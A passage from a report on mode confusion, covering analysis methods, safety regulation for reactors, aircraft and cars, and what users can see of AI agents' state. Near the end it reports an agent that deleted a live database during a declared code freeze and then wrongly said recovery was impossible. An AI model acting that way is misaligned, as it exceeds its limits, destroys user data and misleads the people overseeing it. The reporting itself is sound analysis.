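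Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, looked for every way into roll mode, a default that takes over when another mode is deselected. They began with the 19 ways they knew about and found that several needed exceptions, for example when the two pilots press different buttons at the same moment. The analysis then revealed two more, making 21. The findings seemed unsurprising afterwards, but people familiar with the specification had not been able to produce the full list without the analysis tools.

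They also found a hidden mode, a condition that changes how the system responds without being shown to the pilot. Pressing the flight director switch did not always turn off the mode labels. The result depended partly on whether the other pilot's flight director was on, which a pilot could check only by looking across at the other pilot's display. Joshi and colleagues thought it was probably not a serious problem, but it showed that their search could find hidden modes.

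They then proved that any two different combinations of modes produced different displays. The proof compared the modes on one pilot's side only, so it doesn't contradict the hidden mode. It also doesn't show that pilots would notice the differences. Miller and Potts had listed similar-looking labels for two armed modes as a possible source of confusion, but the proof would hold even if the labels differed by a single letter. The labels "VNAV ALT" and "VNAV PTH" in the 747 study would also have counted as different.

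### Six features to look for

Analysts also need to know which claims are worth testing. Leveson and colleagues published a list in 1997 of six design features that had led to mode confusion in the past. The examples here come from the invented cruise control and from aircraft discussed earlier, except for the button:

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | One A320 window showed both descent angles and vertical speeds |
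| Inconsistent behaviour | A button switches a function on and off in some modes but not in others |
| Indirect mode change | The cruise control drops to Standby below 40 km/h |
| Limit on the operator's authority | A 737-300 leaves vertical speed mode if the pilot asks for too steep a climb |
| Unintended side effect | Changing the rate of climb on an MD-80 removed the altitude target |
| Lack of appropriate feedback | One lamp is lit in both Holding and Standby |

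A feature on this list isn't necessarily a fault, since some indirect mode changes are useful. The list is better for deciding where to look, and a feature is more worrying when it occurs with another.

Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, found an indirect mode change with missing feedback in a made-up flight management system based loosely on the MD-11's. If the aircraft was descending too fast as it neared an altitude where a speed limit applied, the system stopped the descent, then resumed it once the speed was three knots below the limit. The mode label stayed the same throughout, and the pilot saw only a message about the speed limit, which appeared and later vanished. Rodriguez and colleagues suggested also announcing "stop descent" and "begin descent."

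A comparison of the automation's rules with a pilot's guide showed that the two gave different conditions for starting an early descent. A pilot who had learned the guide perfectly would still have had the wrong model of the automation. Manufacturers could make this comparison before printing a manual.

### Asking how a belief could become wrong

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's hazard analysis method, begins with the harm to be avoided. Analysts then draw the control loop, showing who or what controls each part of the system, what commands each controller can give and what feedback it receives. For each command, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, leave it out, or get its timing or duration wrong. Finally, they ask why a controller might act in any of these dangerous ways.

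Missing feedback can often be found by examining the process model, which is the controller's information about what it controls. For a person, this is a mental model, which Thomas (2018), an engineer who teaches the method, labels "beliefs" in a diagram. For a computer, it is a set of stored values. Rodriguez and colleagues explain that a process model can be wrong from the start or become wrong through faulty feedback.

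In the cruise-control example, the harm is a collision with a vehicle behind when the car slows unexpectedly. The driver controls the car through the pedals and gives instructions to the cruise-control computer, which controls the throttle. The speedometer and lamps give the driver feedback. It would be dangerous for the driver to release the accelerator in fast traffic while the system is in Standby. The analyst asks how a driver could wrongly believe it was in Holding:

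| Feedback | What could happen | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The same lamp is lit in both states | Give Standby its own signal |
| Late | The driver glances at the green lamp and looks back at the road just before it turns amber | Change the lamp within a quarter of a second and add a sound |
| False | The green lamp is wired to the "set" button, so it stays lit after the system drops to Standby | Control the lamp from the computer's actual state |

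The last row describes the same mistake as in the Three Mile Island lamp. The earlier comparison of two models would have missed this mistake because it assumed the lamps worked correctly.

Analysts using STPA ask the same questions about the computer. Suppose a faulty sensor reports 35 km/h while the car is doing 100 in the fast lane. The computer switches to Standby, as its rules require. If the speedometer uses the same sensor, the driver also sees the wrong speed.

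STPA can therefore cover wiring, sensors, manuals and training, which a small state model usually leaves out. Murφ can check every sequence that its model allows, but no program can confirm that STPA analysts have thought of every scenario. Designers have good reason to use both. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts STPA to mode confusion in systems that people and automation control together.

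### What these methods can miss

Analysts have to guess what users believe. Rushby thinks this is manageable, because specialists can suggest plausible beliefs or take them from training material, and because the aim is to find bad designs, not to describe a particular pilot's mind. But drivers often don't read the manual, and they may carry over beliefs from their last car. A questionnaire can reveal beliefs that no manual would suggest. In its work on automated driving, the Dutch research organisation TNO (2025) refers to both an excerpt from a BMW manual and a mode confusion questionnaire.

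The methods can also overrate a display. The two lamps removed the error state only because the driver in the model always read them. Real operators miss signals, as the eye-tracking studies showed. If the model allows the driver to overlook the amber lamp, an exhaustive search finds that the error state is possible in both designs. Suppose the car drops to Standby 1,000 times with drivers who don't know about the 40 km/h limit, and they overlook the amber lamp one time in five. The single lamp leaves them mistaken 1,000 times and the two lamps 200 times. To tell these designs apart, the analyst needs probabilities. Bolton, Zheng and Kang add them to this kind of analysis in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, but analysts still have to observe people to estimate them.

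Large systems are also harder to check because every yes-or-no value added to a model can double the number of possible states. Twenty-four such values can produce about 17 million states, and 40 can produce about a trillion. Rushby wrote that programs routinely searched tens of millions. Some programs can handle far more by treating many states at once, but analysts usually have to simplify the model or concentrate on one part of the system. Incident reports can help them choose which part. Miller and Potts cite an MIT study of 184 incidents involving mode awareness, in which 74 percent of the errors concerned vertical navigation.

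A simplified model can miss a hazard. Butler and colleagues describe the crash of an Airbus A330 during a test flight at Toulouse in 1994, when the autopilot unexpectedly changed to an altitude-capture mode. That mode lacked the pitch protection that all the others had. A model containing only the modes and the transitions between them would show the change but not the missing protection. To find the missing protection, analysts would have to model how the aircraft flies in each mode. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, tried to address this limitation by combining an exhaustive search with a simulation that follows events over time.

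Systems that learn from data are even harder to analyse, because nobody has written down their rules. An analyst can list every condition that switches a car's automated steering on or off, but not every view of the road in which its neural network will fail to recognise a lorry. Analysts using STPA can still ask what would happen if the network missed the lorry, and how the driver would find out. The answers may become wrong when the manufacturer retrains the network, so the analysts would have to recheck them with each update.

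## What do safety rules require a system to tell its operator?

Regulators can require manufacturers to fix missing feedback, but how much a rule achieves depends on what the manufacturer has to prove. For the invented cruise control that drops to Standby below 40 km/h, a rule could simply require a Standby lamp. A stricter rule could require a sound as well, and a lamp that catches the eye of a driver watching the road. Another could require the manufacturer to put a hundred ordinary drivers in the car and count how many know, when the lamp turns amber, that the car will no longer hold its speed.

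A safety rule can require that information exist, that operators be able to notice it, or that they be shown to understand it. Current law is quite specific about which information must exist, and sometimes about how to make it noticeable, but it is much vaguer about showing that operators understand it.

### Nuclear power: measure the valve

At Three Mile Island, operators trusted a lamp that showed only the command sent to a valve, not the valve's actual position. After the accident, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, adopted a requirement for "direct indication of relief and safety valve position" in the control room. This requirement, in section 50.34 of the federal nuclear regulations, applies to a short list of companies whose applications to build or manufacture reactors were pending in February 1982, and to later applicants for approvals such as design certifications and combined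 licences. The NRC's *Task II.D* describes a separate item in the agency's post-accident action plan, which covered existing plants. Under it, the NRC called on every holder of an operating licence, and every applicant for one, to provide the same indication.

The requirement leaves engineers free to choose the sensor. In February 1980, the US electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, published *Acoustic Monitoring of Relief Valve Position*, an interim report on using sound to tell whether a valve is open. A switch on the valve measures the position of its parts, while a sensor that picks up the noise of escaping steam detects flow through the valve, so it could reveal a leak even when the switch indicates that the valve is shut.

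Section 50.34 also requires other information the operators lacked. Applicants must provide an unambiguous indication that the core isn't getting enough cooling, for example with meters that show how close the water is to boiling. They must also provide a console that displays the plant's most important safety readings and can indicate when a limit is near, and an automatic indication of whether someone has bypassed a safety system.

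A valve lamp on the back of a control panel would arguably satisfy the requirement about valve position. But applicants must also submit a control room design that reflects "state-of-the-art human factor principles" before they build the panels, so the NRC's reviewers judge whether operators will notice the lamp and know what it means.

Even a requirement this specific can attract opposition once the accident is long past. In 2004 the owners of US boiling-water reactors reviewed the benefits of their separate valve-position systems and sent the NRC the BWR Owners' Group report *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System*.

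### Aviation: modes, alerts and trained crews

Three US rules cover most of the information an airliner must give its pilots. All three apply to the company seeking approval of the aircraft's design, not to the pilots, and they generally don't require changes to aircraft already approved.

The most direct rule on modes is *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations. The aircraft must indicate the current mode, including armed modes, transitions and reversions (changes back to a more basic mode). The position of a selector switch doesn't count as an indication; like the Three Mile Island lamp, it shows only what was commanded. The indications must be visible to each pilot in all expected lighting, and the design must minimize confusion about how the system behaves.

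The Federal Aviation Administration adopted this version in *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), which applies it to new designs and significant changes to existing ones. The Boeing 777 was approved in 1995, so its autothrottle did not have to meet the 2006 standard when Boeing designed it. The HOLD label in the Asiana cockpit did indicate the current mode, as the standard requires, but it would be harder to argue that it minimized confusion about the autothrottle's behaviour. The rule also requires a means of keeping the aircraft within a safe range of speeds while the flight guidance system is in use, and the 777's low-speed protection did not work in HOLD.

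Section 25.1329 requires stronger alerts when automation disengages than when it changes mode. Each pilot must get a visible and audible warning when the autopilot disengages, and a caution when the automatic thrust disengages. A change from one engaged mode to another needs only an indication. This is a large gap, because pilots may miss many mode changes even when the aircraft displays every one as the rule requires.

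The difference between a warning and a caution comes from FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), which took effect in 2011 and sorts alerts by urgency:

| Alert | When the crew must know | When the crew must respond | Colour | Attention-getting signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | At least two senses |
| Caution | Immediately | Afterwards | Amber or yellow | At least two senses |
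| Advisory | No set time | Possibly later | Any except red or green | No minimum |

This is the clearest requirement in the aviation rules that alerts be noticeable. Alerts must also be intelligible in all foreseeable conditions, including when several go off at once, and they must stop when the problem is over. Designers must minimize false and unnecessary alerts.

Manufacturers can show compliance with much less evidence than the rule's wording suggests. According to guidance published by the U.S. Department of Transportation (2013), applicants typically show compliance with section 25.1322 by describing each light or its electronic equivalent. Such a description can establish that a light is amber, but not that a tired pilot will know how to respond to it. The guidance also recommends evaluations in a laboratory, simulator or aircraft, depending on the system's complexity, and says some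 systems may need a demonstration of likely combinations of alerts.

eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* comes closest to demanding proof of understanding. The applicant must show that qualified pilots, trained to use the equipment, can safely perform all the tasks it is meant for. The equipment's behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous". Where safety depends on it, the design must also make the crew aware of the effects of their own actions. An uncommanded transition isn't an effect of something the crew has just done, so it falls more naturally under the requirement for predictable behaviour.

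FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013) introduced the rule both to reduce errors that the design causes and to help crews detect and manage the errors they will still make. On the MD-80, adjusting the rate of climb removed the altitude target. Under the rule, a designer would now have to consider how a pilot who did this would learn in time that the target was gone.

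Section 25.1302 sets no pass mark, such as a number of pilots to test or a proportion who must answer correctly. The FAA works out the method with each applicant, and its *AC 25.1302-1* (2013) gives guidance. The rule also assumes trained crews, so a lot depends on the training, which can be incomplete, as it was for the MD-11.

### Cars: supervising or waiting for a request

Unlike airline pilots, car buyers don't have to qualify on the specific model they will operate. They may drive away in an unfamiliar car after a few minutes with a salesperson, and a relative may then drive it with no introduction.

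Drivers also have to know whether they must supervise the car or only be ready to take over. With supervised assistance, which engineers call Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and corrects its mistakes. The car may not detect those mistakes, so the driver can't rely on it for a warning. With conditional automation, or Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, such as on a motorway. Drivers may look away but must take over when the car prompts them to.

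A driver who treats Level 2 as Level 3 may read email while waiting for a takeover request that never comes, which can be fatal. The opposite mistake only loses the driver some convenience. Both systems keep the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, so the driver can tell little from the car's movement about which one is on.

The United Nations has a regulation for each. Manufacturers must meet these regulations to get approval to sell such cars in countries that apply them, including European Union members.

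UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a form of Level 3. The system must be off when the driver starts the car, and the driver must turn it on deliberately. While it is active, the car must show a dedicated symbol and another indication that drivers can notice in their peripheral vision. A request to take over must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration, and must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must stop as safely as it can, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds.

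With this fallback, Regulation 157 depends less on the driver than a display rule would. If the driver misunderstands the request to take over, or has fallen asleep, the car still stops, though perhaps in a dangerous place.

UN Regulation 171 came into force in September 2024 and covers driver assistance systems that the driver must supervise. The car must show whether the assistance is active or on standby, monitor whether the driver is paying attention, and escalate its warnings if the driver isn't. Manufacturers must design the controls and displays to guard against mode confusion, and must not mislead customers about what the system can do. The regulation relies heavily on keeping the driver attentive because a takeover signal works only for problems the car has detected, which makes it a weaker protection here than in a Level 3 car.

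Neither regulation sets a proportion of ordinary drivers who must interpret the signals correctly before the car goes on sale.

### Do drivers understand what the car shows them?

The most relevant test, published in 2020, used an ordinary production display. Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class with supervised assistance. Half the participants first received a brief introduction to the display's symbols.

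Most people, with or without the introduction, struggled to understand what was happening when the system had not yet detected a vehicle ahead. Most of those without the introduction also had trouble telling when the car had stopped centring itself in the lane. The introduction helped with that, but many who received it still couldn't explain why the steering had become inactive.

The participants only had to watch, so noticing was probably easier for them than it would be in traffic. On the other hand, they had no chance to learn from driving the car.

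Surveys by the same institute found mistaken beliefs among people with and without experience of supervised systems. In 2019, about 2,000 drivers answered questions about five systems that they knew only by name. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Tesla's Autopilot, compared with at most 33 percent for any other system. In 2022, the institute questioned about 600 regular users. Fifty-three percent of those who used General Motors' Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating the car as self-driving, compared with 42 percent for Autopilot and 12 percent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

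The second survey doesn't measure mode errors. Some of those users may have known that they had to supervise the car and chosen not to. This matters to a regulator because a clearer display could correct a mistaken belief but would do little to deter users who knowingly take the risk.

Road studies are smaller. Victoria Banks and colleagues reported in 2018 on 12 people driving a Tesla Model S on public roads and found signs of complacency and excessive trust. In 2024, the insurers' institute reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings about their attention, roughly one every three miles. They learned to respond quickly enough to stop the warnings from escalating. A car can record these quick responses as a success, but a driver can learn when to nudge the wheel without learning what the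 car is about to do.

These studies show that manufacturers can lawfully sell a car whose status display many people misread. All of the cars were built before Regulation 171 took effect, so the results aren't evidence of how well its signals work.

### The Autopilot recall

The United States doesn't apply the UN regulations. Manufacturers certify their own cars against federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate a car after it goes on sale and press for a recall. NHTSA's longest test of this approach has involved Autopilot, which combines cruise control that responds to traffic with a steering function called Autosteer.

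NHTSA opened its investigation of Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas hit emergency vehicles parked on highways. According to The Washington Times (2024), the agency reviewed 956 crashes and found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. NHTSA's *EA22002 Close Resume* concludes that in certain circumstances Autopilot's controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

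In December 2023, Tesla agreed to recall just over two million vehicles, almost all the cars it had sold in the US. AgriNews (2023) reported that the company disagreed with the regulator's conclusion but decided to update the software. In its filing, however, Tesla conceded that the prominence and scope of the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

The changes included more prominent visual alerts, simpler ways to switch Autosteer on and off, extra checks, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, as Teslarati quoted from the recall notice. One change was specifically meant to reduce mode confusion. A letter from NHTSA to Tesla explains that it let drivers switch on the whole of Autopilot with a single pull of the lever. With this option, turning the wheel by accident cancels both functions instead of only the steering:

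| Event | Without the option | With the option |
|---|---|---|
| Driver switches on Autopilot | Car controls steering and speed | Car controls steering and speed |
| Driver accidentally overrides the steering | Steering stops, cruise control continues | Both stop |
| Driver does nothing | Car keeps its speed with nobody steering | Car slows noticeably with nobody steering |

In the middle column, the driver may still believe that Autopilot is steering, and the steady speed seems to confirm it. In the right-hand column, the driver can feel the car slow down, which contradicts that belief even if they aren't looking at the screen.

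But Tesla didn't make the option the default on cars that received the update after sale. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists mode confusion among its subjects and notes that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. It also cites 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. Nobody can tell from that number whether the update reduced crashes without knowing how far the updated cars had travelled.

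PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that with the camera covered, NHTSA investigators found no difference between the old and new software in when the driver warnings began. The new software may still be an improvement when the camera can see the driver, but the test suggests that drivers could avoid some of the stricter monitoring by blocking the camera.

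By January 2026, Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That is a high completion rate for a recall, but it measures how many cars have the software. It doesn't measure how many drivers turned on the single-pull option or now understand when the car has stopped steering.

The second investigation appears to be still open, with no published decision on whether the remedy is adequate. NHTSA has gone further in investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which drivers must also supervise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns the system's failure to detect that poor visibility had degraded it and to warn the driver properly. The agency closed the preliminary stage of that investigation in March 2026. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's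 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that in the same month NHTSA upgraded a Full Self-Driving investigation to an engineering analysis, which often precedes a recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles.

In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described new federal filings and questioned how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted documents. A system may have been engaged during a crash without causing it, and the driver may not have misunderstood the system.

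### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act extends rules of this kind to software that may have no cockpit or control room. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Others fall on the deployer, which in this example is the employer using the system.

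Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. For example, an employer that uses a system to rank job applicants should be able to find out that the ranking is unreliable for applicants with foreign qualifications.

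Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system while it is running to understand its capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to override or stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

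Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes understanding a goal more explicitly than any other rule in this comparison. But it requires providers to enable understanding, which is weaker than requiring the system to show operators what they need to know. A provider could supply an accurate explanation that a recruiter with 400 applications to process never opens. Article 14 also doesn't specify how noticeable an anomaly must be, whereas an aircraft caution must get the crew's attention through two senses. Technical standards may eventually supply such details.

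These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force that July, according to the National Law Review. Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, must now comply from 2 December 2027, and those that are part of certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. Articles 13 and 14 don't apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the EU regulates under separate laws.

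Side by side, the rules look like this:

| Rule | Whom it binds | What must exist | What makes it noticeable | What it demands about understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear, 50.34(f) | Applicants for certain reactor approvals | The valve's actual position | Review of the control room design | No set test |
| US aviation, 25.1329 | Applicants for design approval | Current and armed modes, and transitions | Visible to each pilot | Minimize confusion |
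| US aviation, 25.1322 | Applicants for design approval | Alerts to abnormal conditions | Two senses for warnings and cautions | Intelligible alerts |
| US aviation, 25.1302 | Applicants for design approval | Information for every task | Clear and accessible | Show that trained crews can work safely |
| UN Regulation 157 | Carmakers seeking approval | Status and takeover requests | Peripheral signal, escalating request | No set pass mark |
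| UN Regulation 171 | Carmakers seeking approval | Active or standby status | Escalating attention warnings | Guard against mode confusion |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Limits, accuracy and known risks | No specific signal | Enable overseers to understand |

### Flexible rules or tests with ordinary users?

Manufacturers have good reasons to prefer flexible rules. If regulators had fixed the wording of mode labels in 1990, they might have made it illegal to replace the labels with a drawing of the flight path. Section 25.1302 avoids this by describing what crews must be able to do, so it can apply to equipment invented after the FAA wrote it. Flexibility also lets a company correct a fault quickly. Tesla sent most of its remedy over the air, and a rule requiring new approval for every display change could delay a safety improvement by months.

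Tesla also argues that regulators should look at results, since it reports fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on than off. But these miles aren't comparable, because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile anyway.

Critics reply that a manufacturer's engineers are the wrong people to judge whether a display is clear, because they already know what it means. They want companies to test before sale whether people like the eventual users understand the display, including those who won't read the manual. The US Food and Drug Administration already recommends in its guidance that manufacturers of many medical devices watch at least 15 people from each group of intended users carry out the critical tasks.

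A test with 15 people can reveal a bad design, but it can't prove that a good one is safe. If 18 percent of all users misunderstood a signal, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that all 15 test participants understood it. If 59 randomly chosen people all understood it, a regulator could be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of users would. Across two million cars, that would still allow for up to 100,000 drivers who misunderstand it. A company would need a much larger test, or a design like Regulation 157's that limits the harm when someone misunderstands the signal.

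The two sides are partly compatible. A comprehension test could require that, shortly after an accidental override, nearly all drivers can say whether the car is still steering. It wouldn't prescribe a colour or symbol, so manufacturers could meet it with a voice, a vibration or a sharp loss of speed.

Cost is the more difficult problem, because a realistic test would have to surprise drivers after an hour or two on the road, and the manufacturer would have to repeat it whenever an update changed how the modes behave. Regulators could limit the expense by requiring such tests only for mode changes that transfer control between the driver and the machine, where a mistake leaves nobody steering.

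## What can people see of an AI assistant's or agent's state?

A car has so few modes that a manufacturer could test whether drivers recognize each one. Users of AI products have more things to keep track of, and those things are harder to list. An assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue the text it receives. An agent uses the same kind of model to act, for example by searching websites, editing files or running commands, often while the person who set the task does something else.

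Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to correct the prices on her website and leave everything else alone. She returns later to the message "All prices updated", but she may still not know at least five things. In the table, Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Magentic-UI is an experimental agent that uses websites.

| What she may not know | Why it matters | How one product shows it |
|---|---|---|
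| Which model is answering | A weaker model makes more mistakes | ChatGPT began in August 2025 to show the name when users point at a button |
| What the agent may do without asking | It may delete a page she needs | Claude Code names its permission mode in a status bar |
| What earlier text the model still has | It may have lost the instruction to leave everything else alone | Claude Code can label an option that clears the planning text |
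| Whether a tool ran | A price change may have failed | Magentic-UI lists the agent's actions and keeps screenshots |
| Whether the task is finished | Some prices may still be wrong | Magentic-UI displays a "Final Answer" |

### Which model is answering?

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with an automatic router. According to VentureBeat, it sent each prompt to one of four versions of the model, with an optional "thinking" mode for harder problems. The router could therefore switch versions at any message without the user requesting it, and the user typed into the same box whichever version replied.

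GPT-5's router broke down during the model's launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a statement that the router had been out of service for part of a day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, 8 August 2025). Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that some questions had not reached the reasoning model. Users saw only a poor answer, which could also have come from a badly worded question or a weak model. Pilots are in much the same position when they discover a mode change only after the aircraft misses its altitude.

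OpenAI gave users more control and a little more feedback after the backlash reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). Users could now choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and Plus subscribers could go back to the older GPT-4o. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT also started to show which model had written an answer when the user pointed at the "Regenerate" button. This label helps users who already suspect that ChatGPT has switched models, but others have no reason to point at the button, and the model's name means little to anyone who doesn't know how the models differ.

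In September 2025 OpenAI began testing another kind of switch. When a conversation turned to a sensitive or emotional topic, ChatGPT might pass a single message to a different model and then return to the usual one. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Again, users have to suspect a change before they can confirm it. The accuracy of the answer also depends on the information that OpenAI's software gives the model, because a language model has no built-in way to check its own name.

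### What may the agent do without asking?

Coding agents come closer to a cockpit's mode display. In its documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic describes five permission modes that users can reach from the keyboard, although one of them appears only if they have enabled it:

| Status bar | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| manual mode on | Asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network |
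| accept edits on | Edits files in the working folder without asking |
| plan mode on | Researches and proposes changes, and normally waits for approval before editing |
| auto mode on | Has a second model review its actions in place of the user |
| bypass permissions on | Skips nearly all checks |

The label stays on the screen, so users don't have to remember what they chose. But the documentation describes several behaviors that can cause mode errors like those pilots make. For example, pressing Shift+Tab normally leaves plan mode, but if the agent has just presented a plan for approval, the same keys approve it and the agent starts editing, even if the user only wanted to stop planning.

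Some labels are also incomplete. "Accept edits" lets the agent run certain commands that delete files in the working folder, which many people wouldn't call an edit. "Plan mode on" normally means the agent can't edit the user's files yet, but edits aren't blocked in terminal sessions where the user has made bypass mode available. The status bar shows the same words in both cases, so this is a hidden mode like the one Joshi and colleagues found in a flight guidance system. In the settings file, manual mode is called "default", although auto mode is now the usual default.

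Claude Code can also change mode without a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the agent goes back to manual approvals after the second model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. A session that should start in auto mode starts in manual if auto isn't available. Both changes make the agent ask for approval more often, so a user who misses them will probably lose time rather than files. The MD-80's change to vertical speed mode was more dangerous because it removed a limit.

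Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, spreads the same decisions over several settings. OpenAI lists three common policies for when the agent asks permission, and lets the user choose whether a person or a reviewer agent handles many of the requests. A separate setting determines which files and networks the agent can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes three levels of access. At the first, the agent can only read. At the second, it can write in the user's workspace but normally has no network access, and at the third it has no restrictions. Three policies and three levels already make nine combinations. Users who know the agent won't ask them anything still need to know the access setting to work out how much harm a mistake could do.

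Manual approval looks like the safest arrangement because the user sees each command before it runs. Anthropic's own figures suggest that people stop reading. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The model that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic's published totals are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

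| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding a person's approval to the automatic review would have stopped six more commands out of 1,053. People also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Bainbridge would have predicted this decline in people monitoring a system where almost nothing happens.

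Anthropic published these figures to support a change to its product, and the testers were not protecting their own work. The figures also cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how often auto mode interferes with harmless ones. Still, the gap is very large. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't simply approve everything. They may find it easier to judge a plan against what they wanted, though many of those rejections could be because they changed their minds, not because they found a mistake.

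*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that approval is also difficult because users must remember the agent's goal, plan, past actions and current state to judge one step properly, and existing interfaces give them little help. Auto mode removes most approval requests, but the user then depends more on what the agent shows afterwards.

### What does it still have, and what has it done?

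A language model works only from the text in its context window, which holds a limited amount. During a long job, the software may have to drop or summarize earlier messages. The user can still scroll up and read the whole conversation, so they may not realize when the model no longer has all of it.

The model sometimes loses text while the user is thinking about something else. For example, an optional setting in Claude Code adds a choice that approves a plan and clears the planning conversation at the same time. If the shop owner had said during planning that she wanted to keep the old sale page, she would have to make sure the plan included this. The loss would be much easier to see if a line across the conversation separated the text the model no longer has from the text it still has.

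Agents usually list their actions to show whether a tool ran. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI. One participant used it to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The log recorded three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser screenshot on the same screen showed that the cart held only two.

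A list of actions helps even less when the problem is something the agent didn't do. In another task, the agent had to find all the appetizers with tuna on a recipe website. In most of the failed attempts, it never scrolled down to the site's appetizer section. Every action in the list could be correct and the answer still incomplete, with nothing in the log to show that recipes were missing.

The words "Final Answer" show the user that the agent has stopped. In one task, people working with the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and they got the wrong result in 10 of 12 attempts.

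### The database that could be recovered

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports his claim that the agent deleted his live database anyway.

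The freeze was an instruction in a conversation, and it didn't switch off the agent's ability to change the database. Lemkin seems to have treated it as a mode. In Degani and Heymann's terms, this mismatch was an augmenting state.

Lemkin then needed to know whether he could get his data back. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told him a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved version, would not work. LatestLY reproduces posts in which he says the agent called a database rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version. He tried the rollback, and it worked. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, but in each account the data survived and the agent's advice was wrong.

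The Stack quotes a passage from Replit's documentation that contradicts the agent, explaining that a rollback covers database changes. A rollback would also discard any other work done since the saved version, along with the agent's conversation context, so testing the agent's claim carried some risk. A user in this position would do well to copy whatever is left before trying it.

Whether or not the agent was lying, Lemkin had only its confident statement about the backups and no display of the backups themselves. With a list of saved versions showing each one's date and contents, he could have answered his question without involving the agent.

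Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune, the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a "planning-only" mode. These changes mostly limit what the agent can do. That is probably the right priority, because even with a perfect display, Lemkin would have learned of the deletion only after it happened. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes another case from a few days later, in which a user reported that Google's Gemini CLI agent had deleted his files.

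### Learning days later what agents had done

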